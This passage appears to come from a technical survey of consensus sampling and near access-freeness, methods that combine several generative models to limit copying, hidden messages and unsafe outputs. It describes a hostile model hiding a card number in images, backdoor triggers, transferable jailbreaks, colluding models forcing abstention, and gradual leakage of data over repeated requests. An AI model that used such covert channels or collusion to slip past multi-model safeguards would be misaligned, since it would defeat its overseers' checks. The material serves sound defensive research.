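With s = 1, g(y) is the minimum, so all the models must agree and one safe model is enough. But any model can make the system abstain by giving almost no probability to what the others write. With s = k, the ratio in step 3 is always 1, so the system releases its first draft. That draft is a sample from the mixture, so the lower bound on harmful outputs that every mixture has still applies.

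### Abstaining instead of rescaling

In the running example, the two models are the generator and the safe expert, each token stands for a whole response, and s = 1. The system drafts the harmful token A with probability 0.305 and releases it with probability 0.01/0.305, so a single round outputs A 1 per cent of the time. The lower of the two models' probabilities for each of the four tokens are 0.01, 0.25, 0.149 and 0.001, which add up to 0.41, so the system abstains with probability 0.59.

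| Rounds, R | Probability of A | Probability of abstaining | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 |

With no limit on rounds, the result is the rescaled minimum from the family of power means, and its risk is at most 1/Z times the expert's.

The difference is much larger when the models agree on little. In the earlier example, where two models word their refusals differently, the lower of the two probabilities is 0.10 for the harmful token H and 0.01 for each refusal. Rescaling the minimum gives H a probability of 0.83, higher than the 0.54 under the product. One round of consensus sampling releases H 10 per cent of the time and abstains 88 per cent of the time. Ten rounds would release H 60 per cent of the time, so abstaining protects less as the system keeps retrying.

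Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule improves this trade-off. Any different rule that abstains no more often must give some response a higher probability than consensus sampling does. If the safe models are the s models least likely to write that response, the ratio of the rule's risk to the safe models' risk is higher than it is for consensus sampling.

How often the system answers depends on the overlap of the safe models, which is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each one. When s of the models are safe and they form a majority, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/s)^R. For three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is 0.9^R. The third model can't raise this bound, because the second lowest of the three probabilities is never below the lower of the two safe ones. Bringing the bound below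 10 per cent takes 22 rounds, which also makes the risk bound 22 times as large as for one round.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random 64-bit strings. One of three sources hid a secret of between 1 and 16 bits in its strings. Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed the long secrets but not those of one or two bits. The method can only suppress what the safe models rarely produce, and an ordinary source matches a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so the sources agree on those strings.

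The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in images that looked just as ordinary, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. With s = 2, the results were:

| Method | Unsafe images released | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
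| Mixture | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for each observed rate of zero extends to 12 per cent. Both ordinary sources drew from the same distribution, so Z is about one half. The formula therefore predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, which suggests that the zero abstentions at R = 4 were partly luck.

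The set-up was also as favourable as possible. It used two copies of one model, which overlap completely, unlike independently trained models. The hostile source gave its own image a probability of one, which made it easy to tell apart from the others. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, not a benchmark.

### Two models trained on separate data

Consensus sampling builds on a method for preventing models from reproducing copyrighted works. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train two models, q₁ and q₂, one on each half. For any protected work, at least one of the models was trained without it. Their algorithm, CP-Δ, takes either the minimum or the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales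 the results to sum to 1.

If a work appears in at most m training items, splitting the training data into m + 1 separate parts and training one model on each ensures that at least one model has not seen the work.

Suppose each of two models reproduces a different protected text half the time, and both otherwise write the same ordinary text. Either combination gives both protected texts a probability of exactly zero, because each text has zero probability under one of the models. Agreement therefore prevents a harm as long as at least one model doesn't produce it, so no single model has to be safe in every respect.

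The guarantee is called near access-freeness. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of that of a model trained without the work. Under the strictest measure of distance, this means

p(y) ≤ 2^k × safe(y), for every output y,

where safe is the model that never saw the work. The chance of copying is then at most 2^k times the chance that this model would produce the same text by accident.

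For the minimum, k is at most log₂(1/Z), where Z is the overlap of the two models. For the geometric mean, the bound is 2 log₂(1/Z), with Z calculated for that rule, but it limits only the KL divergence, which is an average over outputs. In the running example, the minimum gives A 2.4 times the expert's probability, the most its 1.3-bit bound allows. The geometric mean has a smaller bound, 1.0 bits, but gives A eleven times the expert's probability.

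Vyas and colleagues tested CP-Δ token by token on two small language models with 350 million parameters each. The minimum had an average bound of 0.228 bits per token, about 7 per cent of the average uncertainty about each token. It also predicted text slightly better than either model alone.

Over 200 tokens, a bound of this size would total about 46 bits, allowing an output to be some 50 trillion times as likely as under the safe model. That is still a strong limit on verbatim copying, because the chance of writing a particular 200-token passage by accident is around 2⁻⁶⁴⁵. But a safe model might give harmful advice once in a million responses, so the bound gives no protection against ordinary harm. The guarantee is therefore much more useful against copied text and hidden messages than against harms that many different responses could cause.

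A variant called CP-k draws a draft from a model trained on all the data. It releases the draft only if that model's probability for it is at most 2^k times the probability under each safe model, and otherwise draws again. Vyas and colleagues tried CP-k on an image generator whose training data contained many copies of two test images. CP-k rejected 3.5 per cent of drafts, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy.

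### Staying close to a trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies near access-freeness when the developer knows which model is safe. It pairs a large model that may have memorised copyrighted books with a small, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the decoder uses the distribution closest to the large model's whose KL divergence from the small model's is within a set limit. This is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, with the small model given the smallest weight that meets the limit. If the models already agree closely enough, that weight is zero and the decoder uses the large model's distribution unchanged.

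The divergences at successive tokens add up to the expected divergence for the whole text, so limiting the divergence at each token also limits it for the whole response. Any allowance left unused at one token carries over to later ones. The decoder also starts with a debt based on the prompt. If the large model assigns some words of the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does, the prompt may come from a memorised book, and the safe model then controls the start of the response. This helps because most of the copying that He and colleagues observed began early in the response.

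One experiment combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the two models, 53 per cent of the factual claims in the combined system's biographies were correct, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

The limit again applies to an average, so rare events can become much more common. With natural logarithms, a budget of 1 for the whole response allows an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the safe model to reach about 9.5 per cent. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token over 200 tokens. Even the smallest adds up to 20, enough to allow the one-in-a-million event every time. They also give a version with a worst-case limit on every output, which produced more fluent text for a given reduction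 in copying but was less factual.

### Using the missing probability to ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it watches. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. These minima usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

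In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants for a travel agency with demanding clients and has about half a million candidate models. At one step, the leading candidates gave a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it requested help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

As long as the true model is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action without asking for help than the demonstrator is to take it. The true model always stays among the leading candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight and α is the cut-off for joining them. The theorems also show that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator,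 although the bound on their probability is weak.

This is agreement with s = 1, with the true model as the safe one. Abstaining is less of a drawback here than in a chat system, because each request gives the imitator more data. The results assume that the true model is among the candidates from the start, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings.

### When agreement guarantees more

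Requiring several models to agree gives a stronger guarantee than one classifier's veto when enough of the models are individually unlikely to produce the harm, their likely outputs overlap enough for the system to answer, the system may abstain, and it responds a limited number of times. A veto guarantees only that the system blocks what its classifier flags, whereas agreement limits the probability of harmful output even when nobody can recognise the harm.

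The number of safe models matters because the bound is relative to the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose s = 2, but only one of three models is safe, with a risk of one in a million, while the other two each have a risk of 60 per cent. The average of the two lowest risks is 30 per cent, so the bound is almost useless. With s = 1, the bound would be one in a million per round, but any single model could force abstention.

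Agreement also fails when the models share a weakness. Some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers, and if such a prompt makes every model comply, the models agree on the harmful answer. A classifier trained to recognise that answer could still block it. Agreement works better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. With three models and s = 2, the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks on current models.

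### Why long texts overlap so little

Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two models choose repeatedly between two equally good words, and one picks the first word 60 per cent of the time while the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their overlap is 80 per cent for one choice, about 37 per cent for 20 independent choices, about 4 per cent for 100, and less than one in a billion for 1,000. On long texts, a system that requires both models to agree would therefore abstain almost every time, although neither has written anything unsafe.

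Real models may do better than this, because they tend to continue a text in the style in which it began. If the first choice settled all the later ones, the overlap would stay at 80 per cent. Short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, also help, because models that agree on the substance have few ways to word it differently.

For longer responses, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution. For example, a small trusted model could write the text using short hints from different large models. They also suggest multiplying the release probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which reduces abstention but makes the risk bound 2^L times as large.

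Low overlap also weakens the bound in CP-Δ. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, point out that a strict limit chosen in advance may be impossible to meet if the two safe models disagree. Calculating the bound exactly is also impractical for whole sentences, so they estimate it from samples. Consensus sampling doesn't need this estimate, because the developer fixes R beforehand and the system abstains when the models disagree.

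### What happens without abstention

A method that always answers can output a text with certainty even when the models barely agree on it. Cohen (2026, not the Cohen who worked on imitation) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that CP-Δ can reproduce a training text word for word. The proof uses a training method built to store each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work returns the work with certainty.

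The other model has never seen the work and might give its exact text a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The minimum is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for that text and zero for everything else, so dividing by Z raises the text's probability to 1. The theorem behind CP-Δ still holds, but its bound is about 332 bits and rules nothing out. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would release the text with probability at most R × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would almost always abstain. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

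*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which is meant to avoid abstention while keeping the guarantee. The paper argues that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling less useful, and that colluding models can lower the chance of releasing safe responses by giving them very little probability. The new method records every rejected draft. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the drafts with the highest release probabilities, up to s of them. It then returns the one whose n − s highest model probabilities have the largest sum, where n is the number of models.

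The paper's risk bound has an extra term:

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the probability that the final selection returns something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible when R is large, but that depends on Z. If Z is 0.001, 100 rounds all fail about 90 per cent of the time, and the first term gives no protection in those cases. The extra term is therefore largest when the models barely agree, which is when consensus sampling would abstain.

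With R = 1, the method always returns its first draft, so it is the same as the mixture. In the image test, it would have released a hidden message a third of the time. With R = 2 and s = 2, it keeps both rejected drafts and chooses the one with the highest probability from any single model, which favours the hostile source. It would then release a hidden message about 22 per cent of the time, falling to about 4 per cent at R = 4. The paper reports that its method was safer and more useful than consensus sampling in experiments, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this when overlap is low.

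### Repeated requests

The bounds apply to one response, so the risk accumulates over repeated requests, as it does for a classifier. Repeated requests can also leak hidden information gradually. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models' influence on one response amounts to choosing among R drafts by the safe models or choosing to abstain. These R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, this is about 2.3 bits, far fewer than the 67 needed for the card number in the image test, but the bound would allow all 67 to leak over 29 requests.

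Cohen proves that near access-freeness has the same weakness in an extreme form. For any k above zero, there is a model that meets the definition relative to pure coin flips but lets a user reconstruct its entire training set by sending enough prompts. The number of prompts grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k. The system therefore has to limit how many responses a user can collect, as well as k for each response.
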